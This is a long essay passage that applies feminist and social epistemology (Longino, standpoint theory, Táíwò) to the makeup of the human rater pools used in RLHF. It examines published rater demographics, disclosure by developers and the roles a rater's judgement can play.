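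3. Shared standards. Members evaluate theories and observations by publicly recognised standards, which also determine what criticism is relevant. They can criticise the standards too, while holding others fixed for the moment.
4. Tempered equality of intellectual authority. Any consensus results from critical dialogue that includes all relevant perspectives, and not from political or economic power or the exclusion of dissenters.

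Lee and Schunn explain that "tempered" in the fourth condition means a person's authority may depend on intellectual capacity and education. The duty to include people that Longino describes does not give everyone an equal say on every subject.

The conditions help to identify where a scholarly community falls short. The inner circle of civil rights scholars that Delgado described had plenty of law reviews, so it met the first condition. If his account is right, it failed the second and fourth, because its members wrote as though minority scholars' work did not exist.

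The third condition is harder to meet than it looks. Scientists often prefer simple theories, but Longino found that feminist researchers tended to value theories that treat different kinds of thing as equals, rather than as versions of one standard kind. A simple theory of households might start with a couple and their children, then describe other households by adding or subtracting members. A theory of the kind these researchers valued would treat a three-generation household as a type of its own. Longino doubts that preferring simplicity leads to truth in every context, and if she is right, a shared standard can itself carry an unmarked default.

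Longino wrote that a community must cultivate dissenting voices as well as allow them. In *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, Hicks asks whether Longino must then want universities to cultivate racist scientists, since they dissent too. Longino's defenders usually reply that such scientists do not respond to criticism and so fail the second condition. Hicks thinks this would be hard to prove, because racist scientists accuse their opponents of the same thing. Hicks also thinks the reply mistakes the reason for excluding them, which is moral. Another reply is that racist ideology violates the fourth condition because it denies people intellectual authority on the basis of who they are.

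The second reply seems better to me than no reply, but it only covers views about who deserves a hearing.

Hicks's moral rule applies more widely, but the community would have to decide which views are odious. Its members may share blind spots about that too, so the rule is safest when it is narrow.

### Standpoint theory's three claims

Harding belongs to the tradition of standpoint theory. Feminist scholars developed it in the 1970s and 1980s from Marx's idea that workers were better placed than owners to understand capitalism. Its defenders make three main claims, which need different kinds of support.

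They hold, first, that knowledge is situated, meaning that people's social position affects what they can easily find out. Donna Haraway, a historian of science, popularised the phrase "situated knowledges", but she did not mean that all opinions are equally good, because she also wanted faithful accounts of a real world. A mild version of this claim is hard to deny, since a night nurse knows things about a hospital that its director does not. A bolder version, that members of a group share an outlook, has met serious objections. Tanesini, in *Standpoint Then and Now*, accepts the argument of Elizabeth Spelman and bell hooks that no experience is common to all women, because nobody can separate what happens to a woman as a woman from what happens to her as Black or white. Tanesini adds that even the claim that most women share significant beliefs because of their position appears false. These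 objections leave the mild version intact, but it does not justify inferring a person's views from a demographic form.

The second claim is that people in marginal positions can have an advantage on some questions. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins wrote about Black women who worked as servants in white households and so came to know their employers' world as well as their own, while their employers knew only one. Alison Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, develops the idea using Blanche, the housekeeper who solves a murder in Barbara Neely's novel *Blanche on the Lam*. The family talks in front of Blanche as if she weren't there. She empties their bins, runs their errands and checks what she learns with other people who know the town's white families. She has to read employers accurately to make a living, and she has no stake in believing what they say about themselves.

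Blanche shows how an advantage could arise, but she is fictional, and Neely chose to make her right. Wylie's case from archaeology is better evidence. Research on gender in past societies grew quickly after women came to make up more than 20% of new cohorts of archaeologists, and it challenged sexist assumptions in nearly every active area of the field. Other things also changed in those years, so the timing does not prove that the women's position was the cause.

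Even where the advantage exists, it has limits. Wylie cites the philosopher Uma Narayan, who observed that oppressed people are often kept from education. Workers in a factory on the Mexican border may know exactly how managers speed up the line without knowing why the company moved the factory there from West Virginia. When Susan Hekman objected that standpoint theorists had never explained why marginal standpoints should be more objective, Wylie answered that one can compare standpoints by ordinary measures, such as how well they fit and explain the evidence. This is a good answer, but it turns the second claim into a series of empirical questions, and the answer to each could support the claim or count against it.

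Harsher critics, including Susan Haack and Cassandra Pinnick, argue that feminist theories of knowledge replace evidence with politics. In reply, Elizabeth Anderson distinguishes neutrality from impartiality, as Tanesini explains. Values may help researchers decide which truths are worth finding, so their work is not neutral. It is still impartial if they accept or reject a theory only on the evidence and on qualities such as explanatory power. A researcher who studies three-generation households out of concern for migrant families must still report it if the residents are unhappy. Anderson's reply works well for such findings, but it helps less when someone judges whether a remark is rude, because values are part of what the person is judging.

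Finally, standpoint theorists claim that a standpoint is an achievement, a critical understanding that people reach by reflecting on a social position, usually with others. Harding points out that Marx did not work in a factory and that Hegel, who argued that the relation of master and slave is clearer from the slave's side, was not a slave. Someone outside a marginal position can therefore learn to think from it, while someone in that position may never do so. Nearly half of those who attended the first conference on the archaeology of gender, in 1989, disavowed any connection with feminism. Wylie concludes that being women in a male-dominated field had led some of them to notice neglected questions without giving them a feminist standpoint.

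This claim defends the theory against the charge that it credits people with insight at birth, but theorists may then be tempted to say that any woman who disagrees has not yet achieved the standpoint. If they do, no disagreement can count against the theory. To avoid this, they need a way to tell who has done the reflecting before hearing their conclusions.

### Two cousins and a remark

Suppose two cousins, Meera and Anita, grew up in the same three-generation house. Meera then spent two years in a local history group with people from similar homes. They read old council files and found that housing officers had listed such households as "overcrowded" even when the homes had spare rooms. Anita has never given the matter much thought. Both must now judge whether this remark to a man of thirty is condescending: "Still with your parents? Don't worry, you'll get there."

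Someone who wants a view from nowhere would expect the cousins to agree on the facts, such as how many men of thirty live at home, but might doubt that there is any further fact about whether the remark is condescending. Someone who wants a fair procedure would have both cousins apply the same written test, such as whether the remark implies that the man has fallen behind, and would naturally make the wording more precise if they still disagreed.

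If knowledge is only situated, the cousins should be about equally likely to notice the word "still", and both more likely than a stranger who left home at eighteen. Standpoint theorists expect Meera to be better than her cousin at explaining what the remark assumes and at recognising the same assumption in politer words. She won't necessarily be more offended, because she has read the files and may find this remark rather mild.

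Longino's account gives no reason to trust either cousin alone. Meera's history group may have settled on a shared interpretation that no member questions, and it would need outside critics, possibly including Anita.

A sceptic will say that Meera has just learned to see slights everywhere. One could test this by asking both cousins to predict something that neither controls, such as how a range of men in that situation would react to the remark. If Meera predicts better, she has learned something, but if she only condemns more, the sceptic has a point. Meera also chose to join the group, perhaps because such remarks already annoyed her, so a proper test would have to choose at random who reflects. Researchers have tried a much lighter version, prompting raters to reflect on their experience before they judge.

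### The person who reaches the room

An institution rarely finds out whether it has hired a Meera or an Anita. It finds someone from the right group and defers to them. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfémi O. Táíwò accepts standpoint theory's basic claims but objects to applying them this way. He describes a phone call in which a journalist, Helen, offered him a story because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. She had in mind people from a poor, segregated neighbourhood. Táíwò is Black, but he is a professor who did not grow up in such a place, and he writes that if he had, the call would probably not have happened.

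He argues that each stage of selection that brought him nearer to the room also made him less like the people he was supposed to speak for. American immigration law favoured skilled workers such as his parents, which helped him into advanced classes and then into university. He compares the roughly 112,000 Nigerian-Americans with advanced degrees to the 82 million Nigerians who live on less than a dollar a day. People who rate text online have also been selected, since by his figure 44% of the world's population had no internet access.

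An unrepresentative person can still be well informed. Táíwò grants that the person others defer to may well know more than anyone else present, and that deference is often better than what came before. He objects to treating deference as a rule, because doing so stops people from asking who is missing.

He prefers what he calls a constructive approach, and his example is Flint, Michigan, which changed its water supply in 2014. Within a month residents reported that the water was discoloured and had an alarming smell, but state officials insisted it was safe. The emergency manager who oversaw the change was African American, like many of the residents, but this had not protected them. The residents worked with scientists, gave their neighbours sampling kits, and proved that the official report on lead was wrong. They knew where to look because of their position, but needed laboratories to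 show what was in the water.

### What "diverse" can mean

Longino and standpoint theorists both want more varied communities. Kristen Intemann, in *25 Years of Feminist Empiricism and Standpoint Theory* (2010), argues that the two sides have moved close together but still disagree about which kind of diversity makes research more objective, and about the role of ethical and political values. She proposes combining them in a "feminist standpoint empiricism".

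Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish three concepts of diversity that people often conflate. Egalitarian diversity is greatest when every group has an equal share of the places. Representative diversity is greatest when each group's share matches its share of some population. Normic diversity increases as members differ more from the dominant group, which a society treats as its norm.

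In their example, restated here for panels of 20 people, a dominant group A makes up 40% of the population and groups B, C and D make up 20% each. Group D has historically had no part in important decisions.

| Panel (A, B, C, D) | Chance that two random picks differ | Replacements needed to match the population | Members from outside A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 75% | 3 | 15 |
| 12, 4, 4, 0 | 56% | 4 | 8 |
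| 0, 4, 4, 12 | 56% | 8 | 20 |

The first column of figures is a common egalitarian measure called Blau's index, which allows for picking the same person twice. It gives the same score to a panel with nobody from D and a panel with nobody from A. The second panel is more representative than the third. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga suggest the reverse, but the proportions do not support this. The third panel ranks first on a normic measure, so which panel counts as the most diverse depends on the measure used.

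Egalitarian diversity serves equal participation, and should bring in more hypotheses and expose more unjustified assumptions. Representative diversity suits decisions that need democratic legitimacy, and it avoids giving rare and unfounded opinions more weight than they have in the population, but somebody has to choose the population. Normic diversity serves justice towards excluded groups and draws on the advantage that standpoint theorists describe. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga suggest judges whose regional dialects match the texts for spotting hate speech in Spanish, and judges from the targeted groups for spotting slurs that the majority tends to overlook.

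A representative pool matches a population's proportions, while a diverse pool contains a wide range of relevant differences, whatever the proportions. A representative pool of 20 may include only one member of a group that makes up 5% of the population, and that member may be as atypical as Táíwò says he was.

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga also distinguish two ways a varied group can judge better. Its members may know different things, or they may share and examine information more carefully because they do not assume that everyone already agrees. The second benefit can arise even when members have the same knowledge, but it requires them to interact, or at least to have some idea who the others are. It may also be uncomfortable, since in some experiments mixed groups found better solutions while feeling less sure of themselves. Reviews that pool many studies report overall effects of group diversity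 ranging from positive to slightly negative.

The benefits of diversity also depend on the task. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga discuss an experiment in which female and minority programmers wrote code that was no less biased than other programmers' code. The programmers worked alone on a problem that the experimenters had already defined, with the variable names hidden. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga reasonably reply that such a task left little room for anyone's experience to matter. But defenders of diversity should say beforehand which tasks leave enough room, or they will be able to explain away any disappointing result.

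### Conditions for a group of judges

Whether its members are scholars or raters, a group of judges would have to meet conditions like these before its agreement deserved much trust:

- Its members differ in ways that bear on the question, and somebody has checked this without simply inferring it from their demographic groups.
- They can criticise the question, the categories and the available answers, as well as one another's judgements.
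- Someone with the power to change the outcome has to answer that criticism, and sometimes does change it.
- The standards are public, open to revision and the same for everyone.
- Members gain authority on a subject by knowing about it, whether through experience, study or both. Neither high status nor membership of a group is enough.
- The people who chose the members and wrote the rules examine their own position, including whom their selection left out.
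- Where a judgement has consequences that others can observe, somebody compares it with them.

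## Who the raters are

The critique's first premise is that the group is homogeneous. This is fairly easy to check for scholars, because universities list their staff and journals print authors' names. But raters usually work anonymously through a contractor, so outsiders learn who they are only if a developer asks them and publishes the answers. Much of the public evidence comes from four projects between 2020 and 2022.

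### Four published pools

In 2020 OpenAI trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, and paid raters to choose the better of two summaries. It used a similar method for InstructGPT in 2022. That same year, Anthropic described how it had trained an early chatbot to be helpful and harmless, and DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, did the same for Sparrow, a research chatbot that could search the web.

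| Pool | People covered | White | Nationality or residence | Has a degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries (2020) | 21 survey respondents | 42.9% | 45% American, 30% Filipino | 85% |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT (2022) | 19 survey respondents | 31.6% | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | 89% |
| Anthropic, main workers (2022) | 28 survey respondents | 67.9% | US-based | 71% |
| DeepMind, Sparrow (2022) | All participants | 81% | All UK residents | 100% |

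Two of these pools had a white majority. In the 2020 pool, white raters were the largest group but made up less than half. Among the 19 InstructGPT respondents, who could choose more than one answer, ten called themselves Southeast Asian and six called themselves white. InstructGPT is probably the most influential of the four because it was ChatGPT's forerunner, and the published figures contradict the claim that a mostly white group of raters shaped its behavior.

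Whether a white majority is unrepresentative also depends on the local population. In the 2021 census, about 82% of people in England and Wales were white, so the Sparrow pool matched the local population closely on this measure. About 58% of Americans were white and not Hispanic in 2020. At that rate, 16 of Anthropic's 28 main workers would have been white, and 19 were. A difference of three people in so small a group is weak evidence that the pool was skewed. Both pools look unrepresentative mainly when compared with everyone in the world who might use a chatbot, and the critic has to explain why that is the right comparison for a given product.

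Anthropic also surveyed a second group of 115 workers, who mostly did red-teaming, which means trying to provoke a model into harmful replies. This group was 82% white, and 35% had no degree, compared with 18% of the main workers. Red-teaming is a different job from rating, so the two groups' figures should be kept separate, but the red-teamers also did some rating. At each turn they picked the more harmful of two responses, and Anthropic used those choices to teach its reward model what to avoid. The 115 therefore matter for judgements of harm, although the 28 main workers are the better guide to judgements of helpfulness. DeepMind's figures can't be separated this way because they combine people who rated Sparrow's replies with people who tried to make it break its rules.

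### What the percentages leave out

The InstructGPT survey was voluntary, and 19 of about 40 raters answered it. Of those 19, six (32%) were white. The survey can't rule out a white majority among all the raters, but that seems unlikely, since it would have required at least 15 of the 21 who didn't answer (71%) to be white. Anthropic's survey of its main workers is more reliable because 28 of about 30 replied.

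The ethnicity categories are also a problem. OpenAI's published list for InstructGPT has entries for Southeast Asians and East Asians but none for South Asians. Ten respondents chose "Southeast Asian", but the only Southeast Asian nationality among them was Filipino, and the percentages imply only about four Filipinos. The most likely explanation is that most of the Bangladeshi and Indian raters chose "Southeast Asian" as the closest option. If so, the pool was still largely Asian, but its "Southeast Asian majority" may be partly a result of the missing category. The omission is also a small example of an unmarked default, since whoever wrote the list apparently did not notice that it left out about a quarter of the world's population.

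These surveys also count people, while a reward model learns from comparisons. Early in Anthropic's project, roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. Later, about half of the main workers came through Mechanical Turk and half through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, but the Mechanical Turk workers supplied 80% to 85% of the comparisons in a typical week. The average Mechanical Turk worker contributed between four and six times as many comparisons as the average Upwork worker. Mechanical Turk paid by the task and Upwork by the hour, which encouraged quicker conversations on Mechanical Turk. Even if a pool had equal numbers of workers from different groups, one group could supply most of the comparisons, and none of the four projects published its demographic figures by output.

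### Which kind of sameness matters

The share of raters with a degree, shown in the last column of the table, varies the least. Even in the pool with the lowest share, 71% of raters had a degree, and in Sparrow's everyone did. Fewer than four in ten American adults over 25 have a bachelor's degree, and the share worldwide is much lower. If the critique had started from these figures rather than from the history of American universities, it might well have addressed graduates before whiteness.

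The raters also worked almost entirely in English, which was the first language of every Sparrow participant. They were fairly young. Fourteen of the 19 InstructGPT respondents were under 35, and none of Anthropic's 28 main workers was over 54. They all had the habits and equipment needed to find paid work online.

Some of this sameness came from how developers hired. Anthropic conjectured that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its answers, so it selected workers mainly on the sophistication and variety of their dialogues. It had tried workers from outside the United States on Mechanical Turk and thought their data considerably worse, but it relied on spot checks, not a systematic study. The policy is easy to defend for a chatbot that will converse in English. But whether or not Anthropic intended it, the policy also filters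 by social position, because fluent written English depends a good deal on where a person grew up and how long they stayed at school.

OpenAI wanted InstructGPT's raters to recognise offensive material about many groups, but for legal reasons it could not hire contractors by demographic criteria. Instead, it asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for, and considered their answers alongside tests that partly measured agreement with its own researchers. This is a sensible workaround, but it measures confidence, and people may be confident about groups they know only from television.

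A rater's nationality probably affects whether they see living with one's parents at thirty as normal. Three-generation households are common in the Philippines and Bangladesh, and raters who grew up around them may be readier to choose response A, which treats the arrangement as ordinary, than raters from a suburb in Ohio. But a 28-year-old graduate in Manila who rents her own flat and earns her living from American clients may regard moving out as an achievement and prefer the response that offers a plan for it. To predict her choice, one would want to know whom she lives with, whom she supports, whether she is religious and why she left home. None of the four projects published this information about its raters. They published nothing on raters' politics either, so the political version of the critique, which Duarte and his co-authors made about psychologists, cannot be tested on these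 raters.

Raters in all four pools also worked for a client who could stop sending them work, a position with no close equivalent among tenured scholars. For its summaries, OpenAI kept the raters it considered good throughout the project and fired those who performed worst. A professor who disagrees with the leading figures in a field risks being ignored, but usually keeps the job. Contractors in Dhaka and Denver may differ in almost every respect and still have the same reason to work out what the client wants. If they act on it, their judgements will converge on the client's norm even without a shared outlook on life.

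This dependence need not feel like hardship. Of the 19 InstructGPT respondents, 17 agreed that their pay was fair and none disagreed. The survey was anonymous, which makes candour more likely, although the raters knew who had sent it. But fair pay would not remove the incentive, and may even strengthen it, because a rater with a good contract has more to lose.

The homogeneity premise is therefore roughly true of race in two pools, doubtful in a third and apparently false in InstructGPT's, but it is true of education and language in all four pools. The critique's four premises are not restricted to race, so a defender of the critique can fairly apply them to graduates fluent in English instead. However, evidence that white scholars overlooked certain subjects is not evidence that graduates overlook the same ones, so the defender has to establish the second premise, influence, separately for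 this group.

### A deliberately varied pool

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to recruit a mixed group of raters for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023, they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate their replies. They hired through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average.

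In the United Kingdom and the United States, they recruited samples that matched simplified census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 separate studies, one for each country with enough eligible workers, and set quotas so that countries with many active workers, mostly in Europe and North America, would not dominate the sample. They let participants describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words and sorted the answers into categories afterwards, so nobody had to choose from a list that left out their group.

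Even so, Kirk and colleagues report that the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. This is partly because a census-matched sample needed at least 300 people, so the two countries that had one took up about two-fifths of the places. It is also partly because of which workers were available. In the Middle East group, 94% of participants were from Israel, and everyone in the North American group outside the United States was Canadian. All participants spoke English, and only about 1% of the contributions were in another language, mainly Spanish. Most participants had already used language models, either directly or inside another product. The researchers found that even the census-matched samples were somewhat skewed compared with recent census data.

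Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their data remain subject to the "tyranny" of the English-speaking crowdworker. Their experience suggests that careful quotas can make a pool of raters much more diverse by nationality while leaving language and platform habits almost unchanged. A Bangladeshi villager who speaks only Bengali and has no laptop would not have appeared in any of these samples, whatever the quota for Asia.

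The sample still improves on the four developers' surveys. It is many times larger, records much more about each person, and links those details to the person's ratings, so other researchers can check whether the differences matter. But it comes from a research project and gives no information about the people developers hire to train their products.

### What developers have disclosed since

The obvious place to look for information about raters is the documentation that developers publish with each new model. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined the reports and system cards (documents that describe a model's training, tests and risks) for six model families from five companies: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Chalkidis assessed each family's documents using ten questions, including how the company hired, selected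 and prepared its annotators. The answers were graded from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete enough to meet the standards of open science).

Only the early GPT and Claude projects, the same ones that appear in the table above, gave demographic details. For later models the documents contain much less:

- GPT-4 and its successors up to GPT-5: nothing further about the annotators.
- Claude 3 and Claude 4: Anthropic works with several "data work platforms", which engage and manage the workers. Their tasks include choosing preferred outputs and testing for weaknesses.
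- Gemini: Google considers diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives". It does not make clear whether these include the collection of preference data.
- Llama 2: Meta tested annotators on grammar, reading comprehension, sensitive topics and agreement with its standards. These tests concerned people who wrote model answers, and may not have applied to those who compared responses. Meta gave neither their number nor their demographics.
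- Gemma and Qwen: nothing about who the annotators were.

Chalkidis makes two mistakes about the older figures. He places 53% of InstructGPT's raters in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, but the 53% refers to ethnicity and the 17% to nationality. He also describes the early raters as predominantly US-based, which is true of Anthropic's pool but not InstructGPT's. Neither error affects the main finding, which depends on what the later documents omit. The audit covers only what companies published, leaves out developers such as Mistral and DeepSeek, and ends with models released in August 2025, so its findings don't extend to the system cards of 2026.

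Commercial secrecy is one possible reason the disclosures largely stopped, but Chalkidis gives more weight to others. Companies now devote their reports to reasoning, images and tool use. They may have had nothing new to say about human feedback if they were still collecting it in much the same way. They also rely more on AI feedback and other model-generated data, so there may be fewer human judgements to describe. The documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4 do not explain how, if at all, the companies used human preference data in training.

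The change in scale makes it hard to believe that developers stopped describing their rating process but otherwise left it as it was, so the old surveys may no longer be even a rough guide. Anthropic released about 160,000 comparisons from its 2022 project, while Meta collected about 1.4 million for Llama 2 a year later. At the same output per person, Meta would have needed almost nine times as many raters. A company that hires hundreds of people through several vendors may get a more varied pool than one that hires 40 and talks to them in a shared chat room, or its raters may all come from the two or three countries where its vendors have offices.

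The lack of information about raters bears on another premise of the critique, that a particular standpoint passes as neutral, though it isn't evidence that the raters are alike. The InstructGPT paper showed that "human preferences" meant the preferences of about 40 contractors, and OpenAI told readers that this group did not represent everyone who would use the model. Later system cards use the phrase "human feedback" without such a reminder, so they no longer connect the judgements to the raters' position, whatever it was.

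### The workforce now

A 2025 survey of 160 data workers in the United States, published by the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, fills a little of the gap. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. If raters' incomes are similar, the pools may combine high levels of education with low and unsteady earnings. That is an unusual social position, and certainly different from that of the engineers who write the raters' instructions. It also strengthens the point about dependence, since people with little income to spare can less easily afford to lose a client.

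The union has an interest in publicising poor conditions, and people with grievances may be more willing to answer its questions. Scale AI, which supplies raters to developers and published a survey of data workers by the consultancy Oxford Economics, has the opposite interest. The term "data worker" covers people who label photographs, transcribe speech and check search results as well as those who compare a chatbot's responses, so a survey of the whole industry cannot show who compared the responses for a particular model.

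As models improved, a typical rater could no longer tell which of two proofs or two diagnoses was correct, so developers began to recruit mathematicians, doctors, lawyers and programmers. In September 2025 xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, laid off about 500 people from its data annotation team, cutting back on generalists, and said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold.

Recruiting specialists as raters is a clear improvement for technical questions. A cardiologist knows about chest pain, so letting her compare answers about it harms nobody. The change will probably make the pools of raters more uniform in education, which was already their most uniform trait, although it could make them more varied in nationality if companies recruit from many countries. But some questions have no specialists. A degree in cardiology does not qualify anyone to decide whether a man of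 thirty should be living with his mother, and a doctor's long training, late start in paid work and eventual high income may give her particular expectations about when adult life begins.

How much this matters depends on who now rates the everyday questions. Specialists might rate them between technical tasks, or the remaining generalists might. Developers might instead rely on AI feedback, in which case the raters' backgrounds would matter much less than those of the people who wrote the principles. To find out, outsiders would need to know how many comparisons each group supplied for each type of question. They would also need relevant facts about the raters beyond their ethnicity, such as the languages they speak and the kinds of household they have lived in. Developers could publish this information without naming any rater or releasing any preference data.

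## What a rater's judgement is for

A developer could publish everything a critic wants to know about its raters, including that nearly all of them left home at eighteen, and still reply that their own views on family life didn't affect the ratings because it had asked them to apply its policy. Whether this is a good reply depends on what the developer wanted the ratings for, which developers rarely explain.

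### How raters differ from scholars

Critics developed the four premises with scholars in mind, but raters have much less control over their work than scholars do. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes such work in detail. It draws on several weeks of fieldwork at two companies that label images for clients, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and on interviews with 24 people, including managers elsewhere in the industry. The workers labelled photographs and video, not chatbot responses, but developers who hire raters through vendors probably create a similar chain of command.

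A scholar normally chooses the question and can reject the terms others use to discuss it, whereas raters get the question, the candidate responses and the criteria from somebody else. At the companies Miceli and colleagues visited, clients usually supplied the categories too. One prospective client in Buenos Aires let a team invent its own categories for the vehicles entering a petrol station, but the team found this uncomfortable. Its quality analyst said they tried to guess what the client would value most.

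Raters can argue, but mostly with the people above them. In Buenos Aires, a worker with a doubt took it to a reviewer, who could pass it to a team leader, then to the quality department and finally to the client. One reviewer remembered being certain of her interpretation until a client corrected it, and then deciding she had been wrong all along. OpenAI's researchers answered questions from InstructGPT's raters and rewrote confusing instructions. Raters' questions therefore had some effect, though it is probably easier to get a rule clarified than dropped.

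Scholars also publish under their own names, so readers can ask them to defend what they wrote. A rater's choice enters the preference data anonymously and shapes the behaviour of a company's product. A rater who dissents for a good reason gains no reputation for it.

Colleagues often doubted the objectivity of the scholars of colour whom Torrez interviewed, but those scholars could at least publish a reply. In the labelling companies, the client was right more or less by definition. When Miceli and colleagues asked people there what quality meant, they gave much the same answer, that it meant doing what the client expects. Scholars also check one another's work as rough equals, while raters and their clients are not equals.

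The designers therefore resemble a scholarly community much more than the raters do, because the designers choose the questions, argue about methods and publish the papers. A rater is more like a research assistant who sorts interviews into somebody else's categories. Few people would say that Delgado's list of leading articles had only white authors because of the background of the assistant who compiled it. But research assistants make some decisions alone, and whether those decisions should reflect their own views depends on the job.

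### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that a rater's judgement can play. (RLHF is the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

In the first role, extension, raters stand in for designers who do not have time to judge every case. They try to choose what the designers would have chosen, and the designers have no reason to keep a label they dislike.

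In the second role, raters supply evidence, which gives designers a reason to change their minds. The evidence may be about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or about a community's views, such as whether people in Manila would find a remark rude. A rater can provide evidence of a community's views by observing other people well, or just by being one member of a representative sample.

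The third role is authority. The raters' judgement counts because of who they are, just as a legislature's vote counts even for people who think it mistaken. Unlike evidence, which gives designers a reason to believe a judgement, authority gives them a reason to act on it whether or not they believe it. Coyne doubts that a lone rater could have this authority. A group might, if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by its judgement.

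Each role calls for a different way of running the ratings.

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy? | Against the designers' own labels, or against other raters | Usually a single verdict, with dissent treated as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Against other raters | Usually a single verdict |
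| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good observers of the community | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement with designers or other raters | The share of raters giving each answer |
| Authority | A random or representative group | Should the system be able to say this? | Not by agreement with designers or other raters | A rule that is fair, with majority vote as the usual starting point |

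A majority verdict suits questions of fact because of Condorcet's jury theorem. If each rater is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of eleven 75%. But on a question where a shared blind spot leaves each rater right only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right 25% of the time, so adding more people with the same blind spot makes the label more likely to be wrong.

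The complaint that raters are all alike means something different in each role. Coyne considers it misplaced under extension. If the designers would have preferred response B, which treats living with one's parents at thirty as a problem to fix, then raters who choose B have done what the designers wanted, wherever they grew up. The complaint then becomes one about the designers' own judgement and their right to impose it. Coyne thinks companies have a fair claim to decide how their products speak, at least in matters of style, and that extension usefully keeps responsibility with them. But extension also lets a few people decide for everyone else. AI feedback raises the same issue, because Coyne treats the choice of written principles as extension even though no rater is involved.

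Coyne adds that we would expect a developer using raters this way to end up with people demographically similar to its designers. That need not happen, since OpenAI used tests and instructions to bring the judgements of InstructGPT's largely Asian rater pool closer to its own.

If raters supply evidence about facts, the complaint is that nobody in the pool knows the relevant facts. Coyne draws on standpoint theory here, since people in a given situation are often the best at anticipating what will harm them. This calls for a diverse pool, whatever the proportions. If raters supply evidence about a community's views, the complaint is that they are a bad sample, and the natural remedy is a representative pool. If their role is to exercise authority, the complaint is more serious, because an unrepresentative pool has no right to decide at all. Good answers would not fix this, just as wise laws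 would not excuse an election that excluded half the voters.

The question about living with one's parents at thirty involves several of these roles at once. How common the arrangement is in a given country is a matter of fact, and a census is a better source for it than any rater. Whether people there would find B patronising is a matter of their views. Coyne would probably leave the choice between a brisk and a gentle tone to the designers. Evidence alone cannot settle whether a chatbot should urge adults to leave home at all, because reasonable people disagree and there is no independent standard to decide it. A rater who clicks "A is better" answers all of these questions together.

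Coyne proposes collecting a separate rating for each quality, with raters, instructions and aggregation chosen to suit it. This is sensible, but it postpones the hardest decision, which is how much each quality should count. Coyne acknowledges this and replies that we can ask of that decision, too, whether designers, evidence or representatives should settle it.

A rater's judgement can serve as both evidence and authority, just as a jury's verdict can carry weight both because juries tend to find the truth and because the court chose the jurors at random. Authority and extension cannot be combined, because raters whom a developer selects for agreeing with it do not represent anyone else. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, unless the designers want to follow the facts or the community's views.

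Developers can also misdescribe raters' role. If a company tells the public that its chatbot reflects the judgement of independent raters, but corrects those raters whenever they depart from company policy, some of the responsibility for bad answers will appear to shift to raters who had no choice. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering".

Giving raters authority is so far more a proposal than a practice. One of Coyne's two examples is jury learning, a method that lets a developer specify which raters in a dataset should decide a case and in what proportions. The developer still keeps most of the authority, because they can pick the jury for each case.

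### What the checks detect

The critique's fourth premise is that internal checks fail. Raters' work may get more routine checking than most scholarship, so whether the premise holds for raters depends on what those checks detect.

OpenAI screened applicants for InstructGPT's rating work by comparing their judgements with those of its own researchers. It measured how often each applicant agreed with the researchers in flagging sensitive text and in ranking responses, with a soft cutoff of 75% on each. Researchers also graded the applicants' answers to sensitive prompts, looking for a score of about six out of seven. Coyne treats InstructGPT as a clear case of extension because of this screening and because the researchers described themselves as aligning the model to their own preferences.

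The researchers named the raters' and customers' preferences alongside their own. Their instructions for the final evaluations told raters to settle borderline cases by asking which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant, so the rater's own taste decided the cases in which background seems most likely to matter. Coyne criticises instructions like these for leaving raters unsure whose standard to apply, so that some are likely to guess at company policy while others consult their own values.

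Screening the raters for agreement with the researchers also did not make them unusually likely to agree with one another. Their agreement rate was 73%, below the 77% in a second group that OpenAI hired from the same vendors without the screening test.

Anthropic did nearly the opposite in 2022. It banned a few workers for very poor data but did not filter the rest on agreement, and it mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Its researchers later judged about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. That would be close to failure for a developer that wanted raters to extend its own judgement. Coyne instead reads Anthropic's project as a search for evidence, in which case the disagreement may be informative.

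If so, the complaint about composition applies more strongly to Anthropic than to OpenAI, because who the raters are matters more when a developer leaves more to their own judgement. About thirty American workers, chosen largely for the quality of their conversations, are a poor sample of any community's views on harm.

Another common check is to compare raters with one another. Suppose that ten raters judge the remark that Meera and Anita considered, "Still with your parents? Don't worry, you'll get there." Seven see nothing wrong with it, and three find it condescending. Each of the seven agrees with six of the other nine raters (67%), but each of the three agrees with only two (22%). If the developer drops everyone who agrees with fewer than half of the others, only the seven remain, and agreement across all pairs of raters rises from 53% to 100%. The figures would be the same if the three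 had given those answers by clicking at random, so agreement alone can't show whether a rater was careless or noticed something that most others missed.

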